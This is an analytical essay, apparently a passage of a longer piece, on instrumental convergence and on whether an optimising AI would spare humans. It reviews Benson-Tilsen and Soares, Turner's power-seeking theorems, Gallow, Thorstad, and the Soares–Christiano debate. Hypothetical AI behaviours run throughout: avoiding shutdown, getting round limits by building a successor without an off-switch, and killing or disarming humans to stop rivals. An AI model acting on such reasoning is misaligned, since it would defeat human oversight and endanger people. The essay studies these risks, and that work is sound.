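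A deadline does not make the machine stop, however. After noon, everything it could do has the same expected utility, from switching itself off to taking apart the solar system, so the designer would have to add something that favoured switching off. The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal were to be as sure as possible that the car had been pink, more checking in the afternoon would still improve the machine's score.

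Limiting a machine's goal to one place doesn't necessarily limit where it acts. A machine whose goal concerned only a car in one garage could still have reason to guard against fires, thieves and asteroids from outside. Some commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting what the machine may use instead, for example by allowing it a fixed amount of energy to make ten paperclips. The proof would then apply to the allowance. If every plan that left part of it unused could be improved, the machine would use all of it but no more. The designer would still have to define what counts as using energy, since the machine might otherwise get another machine to use it for it.

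Finally, gathering some resources uses up more than it yields. A collector that takes ten joules to build and delivers only eight in its lifetime leaves the machine with less energy, so the machine would not build it. Added risk has the same effect, as when closing the last gap made the shell more likely to collapse. These limits mostly protect resources that are thinly spread or far away, such as dust between the stars. They would do little to protect Earth's sunlight, which is as strong as the light on the rest of a shell with the radius of Earth's orbit.

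## How does this relate to instrumental convergence?

The argument that an optimiser would take the resources humans live on combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is the sign result, which says that an optimiser takes any net gain in expected utility, however small. This follows from the definition of argmax and holds for every goal. The second is instrumental convergence, which in the case of resources means that having more resources is a net gain for most goals. The definition of argmax does not imply this, and whether it is true depends on which goals we count and on what an agent can do with energy and matter.

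The sign result and instrumental convergence can each hold without the other. An optimiser that wants the Sun left undisturbed accepts every net gain, but building a solar collector would be a net loss for it. A farmer who settles for a decent harvest isn't an optimiser, yet water is useful to him whatever he decides to grow. We need both claims to predict that a machine with an unknown goal would take even the last half-billionth of the Sun's light. The sign result is arithmetic, so the dispute is mostly about convergence.

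### Having resources and pursuing them

Omohundro argues that different goals converge on acquiring resources because every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy. As Arbital quotes him, "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Arbital illustrates this by imagining that we land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We would have no idea what it was for, but we would guess that someone had built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with so many purposes.

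An agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would help it. In Arbital's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That would serve her goal better than staying at home, but she would not buy it, because another seller charges $400. To predict whether a machine will gather resources, we have to compare the best plan that gathers them with the best plan that does not. According to Arbital, this comparison usually favours gathering when the category is as broad as "acquire more resources", but that is much less certain for narrow strategies, such as mining with pickaxes, because a clever agent may know a better way.

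Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims of increasing strength. *Goal Realization* says that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

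His example doesn't apply to a machine that is indifferent to humans, because the machine's utility function gives no weight to the things that hold him back. But it does show that we can't infer catastrophe from "power is useful" without a premise about what else the agent values. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example that also applies to indifferent machines. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to earn, and he might fail. Likewise, if a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources it doesn't need would only delay the delivery.

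People sometimes answer that gathering resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't tell how large the costs are without knowing what the agent wants. He is right about the milk example, where any needless delay is a cost however clever the machine is. But for a paperclip maximiser, the cost of a plan is the number of paperclips the machine gives up by following it, and a more capable machine could give up fewer.

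### What counts as "most goals"

Arbital defines convergence semi-formally. It starts with all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and treats each as a utility function that receives a description of an outcome and returns a number. It discards those that take too long to run or that make it infeasible to search for good plans. It then divides the agent's plans into two groups, such as those that gather more resources and those that do not. Gathering resources is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of the remaining utility functions, the best plan the agent can find is one that gathers more resources.

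Nobody has done this count. Arbital calls the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary and relies on an intuitive judgement about whether a strategy would reach it. The result could also depend on details of the definition. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so before any filtering about half are exactly 1,000 bits long and 99.9 per cent are at least 991 bits. Short programs such as "count the paperclips" are a tiny fraction of the total. In some languages, however, a long program can consist of a short one followed by code that never runs, which would give simple goals more weight.

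Even a count of 99 per cent would describe a default, not a law. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if most of the other utility functions she might have had would favour doing so. Arbital also presents convergence as a claim that designers who want a machine that doesn't gather resources will have to make it that way deliberately, not as a prediction about what laboratories will build.

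The agent needs no separate desire for resources, so it will also give them up when that serves its goal. Similarly, a strong chess program usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one for a better chance of checkmate.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to show formally when an agent would leave part of the world alone. Their model universe has a fixed number of regions, each in some state at any moment. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources and produce new ones. Resources can include machines and know-how as well as energy and matter, so the model can represent space travel as actions that become available only once the agent has the right equipment.

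The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

U = U₁(final state of region 1) + U₂(final state of region 2) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The agent chooses by argmax over all the plans its resources allow. Everything in the model is finite, so there is always a best plan. Let h be the region where humans live. The agent is indifferent to h if Uₕ has the same value for every state that h could be in.

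Here, an action is *productive* if it yields some resource that the agent didn't put in (Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such actions "non-null"). A *cheap lunch* is a sequence of actions within one region, where each action returns at least the resources put into it and at least one is productive. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the plan leaves spare.

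The intended example is solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. Panels don't strictly fit the definition, because it requires every action to return what it used, and the energy spent on building a panel isn't recovered until the panel has run for a while. One could fix this by treating building the panel and recovering the energy as one long action.

Their first theorem is that if the agent is indifferent to h, and some best plan is compatible with a cheap lunch in h, then at least one best plan includes a productive action in h. The agent loses nothing by having the lunch, since it doesn't mind what happens to h and gets its resources back. But it may gain nothing either, so a plan without the lunch may tie for best, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will act in h.

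Their second theorem does imply this, under stronger conditions. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from h. Suppose there is a plan b for the other regions and a cheap lunch in h such that:

- the cheap lunch is compatible with b;
- the lunch supplies, in time for each step, the extra resources that b needs;
- U(b) > u.

If the agent is indifferent to region h, every best plan includes a productive action in h. Let c be the constant utility of h. Combining b with the cheap lunch gives a utility of U(b) + c, while a plan without any productive action in h gets at most u + c, which is less.

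The condition U(b) > u again depends only on the sign of the difference, so a lead of a trillionth of a paperclip would satisfy it. But the theorem assumes that h's resources would improve the outcome if used elsewhere. It does not show for how many goals this is true, so it does not establish the "most" in the definition of convergence.

The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one productive action in h, which might be putting up a single solar panel in a desert or buying ore from people who live in the region. To show that the agent would strip the whole region, we would have to show that every plan that stopped short of this could be improved, as in the condition about one more joule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that Earth would offer plenty of such improvements. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and animals on it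 store about 10⁸ joules more.

A third theorem covers agents that care about h to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of h can make to the agent's utility. If the other conditions hold and U(b) > u + Δ, every best plan still includes a productive action in h. For the machine that lost one unit of utility when Earth went dark, Δ was 1.

This theorem helps clarify what Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument need to show. He describes two kinds of misaligned goals that could lead to disaster. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent counts human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, it values its other goals so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh even a large loss. In the model, Δ is too small in the first case and U(b) − u is too large in the second. Thorstad accepts that machines may have slightly wrong goals, but doubts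 that anyone has shown their goals will be this wrong.

### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe in which each region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

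Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. The humans' region starts as 1 0 1 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The other region starts as 0 0 0 and has weight 1.

| Plan | Humans' region at the end | Other region at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Use only the other region | 1 0 1 | 1 X 0 | 1 |
| Burn the humans' region | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |

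The agent burns the humans' region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this holds more generally. If the other regions, all with positive weights, contain at least m zeros at the start, every best plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the humans' region. Suppose a plan left two of these bits unburned. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside the humans' region, because that region had supplied too little energy to turn all the original zeros into 1s. It could have burned one of the two spare bits instead and used the other, if necessary, to set the bit it had saved to 1. Either way, a better plan existed. A single bit may survive because there may be nothing left to spend its energy on.

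Giving the humans' region some weight doesn't necessarily protect it. If its weight is 2 in the example above, the best plan turns it into 1 1 1, using energy from the other region. People who wanted to keep the pattern 1 0 1 would lose it whether the agent was indifferent to their region or valued it highly. In general, if the region has positive weight, every best plan leaves at most one 0 in it and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s.

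Whether the agent burns a particular bit can also depend on what else is available. If one region contains a single 1 and another, with a higher weight, contains a single 0, the agent burns the 1 to change the 0. But if a third region, with a weight between the other two, also contains a 0, the agent burns that 0 instead and leaves the 1 alone.

The toy universe builds in much of what Omohundro argued for. Every region the agent cares about can use more energy until all its bits are 1 or X, and burning a bit always yields more energy than it uses. The goals in this universe differ only in how much weight they give each region, so we can't use it to estimate how many goals would favour gathering resources in a world where goals differ in other ways.

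The general model also leaves out several things that could make a real machine hold back. The agent knows exactly what each plan will lead to, so it never has to weigh the gain from a region against a small risk of losing everything. It can act in all regions at once and take as many steps as it likes. Its utility depends only on the final state, so delay doesn't matter unless some region's state includes a clock. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so stripping one region of resources can't directly damage its neighbours.

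Other agents appear only as part of a region's workings, and the agent can predict whatever they do. The agent itself stands outside the universe, so nobody can damage it or switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits and point out that no real program can maximise expected utility exactly, so we can't use their model to predict when a given program would begin to strip regions of their resources. They expect a program that came close to maximising would strip them if it could work out how.

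### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the word "most" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In this model, an agent moves through a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The outcomes of its actions may be uncertain, but it always knows which state it is in. A policy specifies the agent's action for every state. They asked what the best policies have in common across different rewards in the same environment.

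An agent has to choose between two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other leads to a corridor with two rooms, and the agent can stay in either room for as long as it likes. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so most of the assignments favour the corridor. With 999 rooms, and all the rewards different, 999 out of every 1,000 assignments would favour it.

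The general theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the other outcomes worth considering. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid being switched off, if being switched off is a single state they can never leave and they could end up in other such states instead. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding an immediate death, though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

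Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions being considered, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, which is the average reward of a single state. A state from which the agent can reach either of two final states in one step has a power of 2/3, and one with three such options has a power of 3/4, because the highest of several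 random numbers tends to be higher than a single one.

An action can give an agent more power in this sense and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, where it can still reach three final states, or north-east, where it can reach only two of them, but more directly. Going north gives it more power (3/4 against 2/3), but is the best choice only if the state it can't reach from the north-east has the highest reward, which is true for a third of the reward functions. For the other two thirds, going north-east is better because it leads more directly to the state with the highest reward.

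Their theorems concern options, which need not mean energy or land. They suggest, for instance, that optimal policies tend not to smash a vase straight away, because an agent can do more in a room with an unbroken vase. The theorems don't rule out that destroying a living planet would likewise close off more options than it opens. The paper only conjectures that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and only for agents that value later rewards almost as much as earlier ones.

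Applying these results to real AI systems is harder still. The theorems are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas training rarely produces an optimal policy for a complex task. Counting rearrangements also treats them all as equally relevant, even though designers usually try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues mention both limits and say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, and note that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

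Thorstad raises three objections. He first argues that shutdown avoidance is the wrong thing to prove, because it would explain why people couldn't switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try.

His next objection concerns the counting of states. He replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rearrangements favour going there and staying. If we accept this conclusion, the danger has an easy solution. We could reject it by saying that the states of Dreamland are too similar for an agent to value them differently, but then we are relying on what real goals are like rather than on counting states. I think this dilemma seriously weakens the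 bare counting argument, because anyone who says that goals distinguish between amounts of paperclips but not between sheep needs a separate reason for believing it.

His last objection is that we can learn little from the rearrangements about how a particular agent behaves. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that they aren't swapped. We could add blackmail and murder to the list, so that most rearrangements ranked a crime highest, and he would be no more likely to commit one. His upbringing and capacity to learn explain why he has his values. He expects something similar of a superintelligence trained on reasonably good, though imperfect, data. That expectation is disputed, since many people who worry about power-seeking think training could produce goals quite unlike the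 intended ones. The theorems can't settle this dispute because they don't model training.

### Random desires

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion with a similar argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and accepts, for the sake of argument, that without careful design her desires would be a random sample from all possible desires. He gives each complete way the world could be a number for how well it satisfies her. These numbers are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value.

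Sia maximises expected utility, so the sign result applies to her. However, Gallow proves that in a one-off decision Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as she is to prefer B to A. She is therefore no more likely to prefer gathering resources than to prefer leaving them alone. If there are n acts, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter when n is 3.

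Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible outcomes averages many such numbers, so its expected utility usually lies nearer the middle. When there are at least three acts, those with more variable expected utilities are more likely to rank highest, and also more likely to rank lowest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

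She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that would make her choose a. She changes her desires only if "change and get a" satisfies her current desires better than both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the utilities of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, this happens one time in three.

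Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, she waits unless today's is the best of the ten. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette, other things being equal, because more of her possible courses of action begin that way. Removing humans from the world might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on us.

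Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. But a 50% chance of either act is not very reassuring when one of the two would destroy the Earth. With a million acts to choose from, each might be unlikely, yet the agent could still be very likely to choose a harmful one. Gallow shows that random desires don't particularly favour gathering resources, but he doesn't show what share of a powerful agent's options would harm people.

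They also depend heavily on what "random" means. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a world completely, there are about a million possible worlds, and Gallow's method assigns each an independent number. No program of 1,000 bits could store a million unrelated numbers, so almost none of Sia's possible desires would qualify as utility functions under Arbital's definition. The goals that writers on convergence discuss, such as making paperclips, follow a pattern: more of something is always better, and resources help to produce more of it. Randomly assigned numbers hardly ever follow such a pattern. Gallow is therefore right that we can't derive convergence from complete ignorance about an agent's desires, but Arbital could still be right about goals that have a short description. Neither method can establish which goals training produces, and Gallow thinks that requires empirical work.

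Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, falls between these views. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. For example, one plan might yield more steel and another more computers. He thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that could have both the steel and the computers wouldn't have to choose between them. The machine that can build a shell around the Sun is such an agent, but its behaviour tells us little about an agent that still has to compete and bargain for what it gets.

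### Goals about actions and limited domains

Gallow's complete descriptions of the world include what Sia does, so she might object to taking the Earth apart even if she liked the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares exclude preferences about the agent's own actions by scoring only final states. Some critics think this is a serious omission, because an agent can maximise a utility function that covers its own actions, or only a small part of the world, without any reason to gather resources.

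A chess program that considers only legal moves is a simple example. Breaking into its opponent's computer might raise its chance of winning, but this isn't one of the plans it compares. The sign result still holds among the plans it does compare, so it will choose one legal move over another if the move scores a millionth of a point higher. Chess programs of this kind play far better than any human, so limiting an agent's options needn't make it bad at its job.

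Preferences about actions can be more flexible. Suppose one trading program aims only at profit. We could give a second program a score of 1 for making the trade the first would make if that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The second program is also an optimiser, and it makes the same money as the first from legal trades. But an illegal trade worth a billion dollars still scores 0, because the second program's utility function doesn't include the size of the profit.

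If we can define utility over actions however we like, we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else. So proving that every advanced AI will be an optimiser wouldn't show that it will gather resources. We would also have to show that its goals concern the state of the world at large, and that more resources would help it achieve them.

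People who still expect such goals can reply that these goals are easier to train. A bank can tell every evening how much money a program has made, but a court may take years to decide whether one of its trades was legal. Judging actions could become harder as machines grow more capable, because people may not be able to tell when a machine is deceiving them. To get around this, a developer could first train a program to pursue results and then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost of training, and it would not help if the first program was already dangerous.

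Another reply is that limits on action may not last. Arbital calls one version the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If designers rule out a harmful plan by adding a term to the utility function, the new best plan may be the most similar one they failed to rule out. For instance, a machine that must keep its own off-switch might build a successor without one. Competition could also tempt companies to remove limits that slow their systems down, and machines that design other machines might leave such limits out.

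The worry about loopholes is strong when the designers' rule only approximates what they want, but weaker when the limit is part of what the machine values. By the usual argument for goal preservation, a machine that valued acting legally would give a low rating to a plan to remove that value, just as a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become content with what it had. People seem to have limits of both kinds. An employee may look for ways around a rule about getting permission, but not around being kind to his wife. Nobody yet knows how to check which kind of limit a very capable machine has learned.

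Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to limit what their systems do. A company that lets a program manage its accounts doesn't want it to search through every possible use of the money, and a program that writes code to order can do its job well with an objective that covers only the code. These reasons weaken as people give machines broader tasks, because it is much harder to list the acceptable actions in advance for a machine that runs a whole company than for one that plays chess.

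## Would an optimiser spare humans if sparing them cost almost nothing?

Suppose an argmax optimiser is indifferent to humans, has no limits on what it may do, and can reach the whole Solar System. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that it doesn't have to choose between Earth and the rest, because it can take both. He is answering the many people who expect it to leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy and matter elsewhere. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, but the small size of that share gives the machine no reason to go without it.

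Yudkowsky compares the machine with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss the money, but he won't send it to you. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a fancy cookie "if he wanted to", and isn't accusing him of meanness. Whether Arnault spends the $77 depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

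The comparison with Arnault is unfair in one way, because eight billion people could ask him for $77 and giving it to all of them would cost about $620 billion. He has a reason to refuse even if he is generous, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. But this difference doesn't give a paperclip maximiser a reason to spare it. Setting a precedent worries only someone who would otherwise like to help, and the maximiser has no wish to help even the first person who asks.

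A machine that aimed to keep people alive would need very little of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the needs of all humanity at 800 gigawatts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. When he considers why any machine would take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts, he answers that a company whose AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another AI. Some machines might use little energy, but Earth would still go dark if one of them took all the sunlight and the others didn't stop it.

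### Paying for sunlight

Perhaps humans could get their sunlight through trade. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer some hope, since it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
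| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time because Sylvania gives up 15 buns to make ten hot dogs, while Freedonia gives up 22.5.

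The law compares trading with leaving each other alone. It assumes that the Sylvanians keep living and working on their own land, so it doesn't cover the case where Freedonia takes the land. Suppose having Sylvania's land would save Freedonia ten hours of work, while trade saves it only one. If Freedonia were an indifferent optimiser, it would conquer Sylvania whenever doing so took less than nine hours.

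Humans could keep their sunlight by trade only if they offered the machine more than it could produce with that light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares the plan to raising $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. Even if the biscuit were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much while shops sell one for less. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they could often gain more by taking the land.

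Yudkowsky told the podcast *Bankless* that people keep cows, which are less clever than we are, because cows can turn grass into meat and we haven't yet learned to do that ourselves. He expects a superintelligence to be better at design than natural selection, and so to have no such need of us. A new machine without robots might well need people to do physical work for a while, and he thinks hiring them would probably be its fastest way to get started. That would give it a reason to keep people alive until it had built something better.

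### What the machine gains and what it loses

Soares discusses the same problem in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers a machine that is truly indifferent to humanity. He argues that such a machine has a reason to harvest Earth's plants and animals if they yield more energy than harvesting them uses, even if the Sun has more. The extra energy could speed up its thinking, its designs or its space probes, and the probes could then reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

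How useful the energy in living matter is depends on when the machine gets it. If living matter holds about 10⁸ joules per square metre of land, as Soares and Benson-Tilsen estimated, the total is about 1.5 × 10²² joules. That is as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in a day, which could be useful to a machine still confined to the planet. But the Sun puts out the same amount in 40 millionths of a second. A machine with a finished shell around the Sun would gain almost nothing by burning the forests, although the gain would still be positive if burning them took less energy than it released.

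We can write the choice as an inequality. The machine takes what humans need if

g − c − w > 0

Here g is the utility the machine gains by taking, and c is the utility it loses by taking, including through any added risk. The weight w is the extra utility it assigns to an outcome in which humans survive. All three must be in the same units, so let the machine's utility be proportional to the resources it uses, with all the resources it could ever reach counting as 1. If the machine is indifferent to human survival, w is zero and the condition reduces to Soares's test, g > c. If it assigns more utility to outcomes without humans, w is negative.

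The table gives some invented values, in billionths.

| Machine | g | c | w | g − c − w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, taking is cheap | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Takes |
| Indifferent, taking is costly | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Spares |
| Slight concern for humans | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | −1.1 | Spares |
| Even slighter concern | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Takes |
| Slight dislike of humans | 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Takes |

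An optimiser will act on a gain of a billionth, but a loss or a concern of two billionths will stop it. The smaller g is, the less it takes to reverse the choice. If g were a trillionth, the machine in the fourth row would have 500 times the concern for humans needed to offset the gain.

### The threat of a rival

Soares has a second reason to expect an indifferent machine to kill us. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a match for the first even if humans alone were not. He thinks the machine would find it easier to take humans apart than to secure everything it owns against a rival, or to monitor clever people trying to evade surveillance. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the machine can't control when humans might build a rival, which could force it to act early. Machines that had agreed to divide up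 the universe would have a similar reason to prevent newcomers, since each newcomer would want a share.

This gain need not be tiny. Suppose that leaving humans free gives them a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that takes half of everything. The machine's expected loss is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the billionth in the table.

However, the machine could also disarm people without killing them, for example by confiscating their computers, so it would have to compare the best plan that kills everyone with the best plan that doesn't. One commenter on Soares's post argued that a powerful machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that this wouldn't take a lot of resources compared with feeding the humans. That seems plausible for a machine that already runs most of the Solar System, but a machine that has only just overtaken us would not have enough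 resources to do this.

### One part in a trillion

The fullest reply to Soares came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments under the post. Christiano thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he complains that Soares never says how much a machine would gain by killing us. He guesses that it could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

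Most of this gain comes from saving time. A machine that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people. Christiano finds this scenario more important and easier to believe than the shell around the Sun. Keeping Earth livable would slow the machine down, probably by closer to a month than a year. During that time some distant galaxies would move out of reach, but only a minuscule fraction of the total. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

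He says the same of the danger from humans, at least for a very powerful machine. By spending much less than a trillionth of its resources, it could reduce the chance of serious trouble from us to much less than one in a billion. But when the gains are this small, even the remaining risk could matter. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a tenth of everything is an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times larger than a gain of one trillionth.

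Christiano concludes that Soares has left out the most important consideration, which is whether the machine would have any preference about human survival. Sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the value of those resources.

He gives several reasons to expect a machine to have some concern for humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would gladly spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A machine could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and he expects the process that forms its preferences to be messy. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it didn't care at all. He could accept a probability as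 low as 50 per cent that it would care, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

Some of Christiano's other reasons why a machine might spare us involve bargains with people it will never meet. Humans who kept control of their own AI, in some other part of reality, might run simulations of machines that wrongly believe they have conquered humanity, and reward those that treat their humans kindly. A machine that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare us in the hope of a reward. A one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth of a universe has an expected value of a billionth of a universe, which matches his highest estimate of the gain from killing us.

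He still thinks a takeover could easily kill billions, mainly because powerful machines might go to war with each other. A machine that grows its industry a few days faster may end up with a much larger share of resources, even though machines as a whole end up with hardly any more. A weak machine might also kill people to win, either by carrying out threats or because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them. Or a machine might be driven by something besides resources, such as a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, a need to hurry, or simple dislike of us. He thinks each of these is more likely than a machine that doesn't care about us at all killing us incidentally for our resources.

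If sparing humans delays an impatient machine, the loss can be much larger. A machine that values everything one per cent less for each year it has to wait loses about 0.08 per cent of the total value from a month's delay, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth of the total. Slight concern for humans would not make up for that. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient machine has less to gain from distant galaxies and more reason to accept a deal now.

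### Can a machine care just a little?

Soares replied that his post was about indifferent machines, and added a sentence at the top to say so. He understood Christiano to already accept that such a machine would kill us. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single machine could quickly gain a decisive lead. He also believes that making a machine care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem of giving a machine the goals we intend.

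Defending the same view to *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agreed that a machine would spare us if it cared about us "by a very tiny fraction". But he compared making it care that much to making a computer run Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires writing all of Windows 11.

The comparison with writing Windows works well for a designer who is trying to instil a particular concern, because the hard part is specifying what the machine should care about, and giving that concern a low weight doesn't make it easier to specify. Christiano, however, is talking about concern that arises without anyone designing it, as when many people respect gods they don't believe in, though nobody set out to make them do so. We can infer little about which preferences a messy training process will produce from how hard it is to write Windows on purpose.

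Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care slightly about something *like* humans, but he doubts that living humans would satisfy it best. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the suffering of wild animals if they could, and a machine might likewise replace us with a version it preferred. He argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of our psychology. A mind with very different details would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.

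*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, develops this point by imagining a machine that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The machine might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, since they are the most numerous. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies to themselves, so that the first person to master the system became its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, to show that people would choose very few of the many ways a machine could care about humans a little.

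Greenblatt thinks it is fairly natural that a machine might respect the wishes of whoever already exists, as he expects humans would if they found aliens who wanted to keep their planet. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a critic objected that this generalises from a single example, since humans are the only minds of this kind we know. The objection is fair, but having only one example also makes it hard to be confident that machines would lack this respect.

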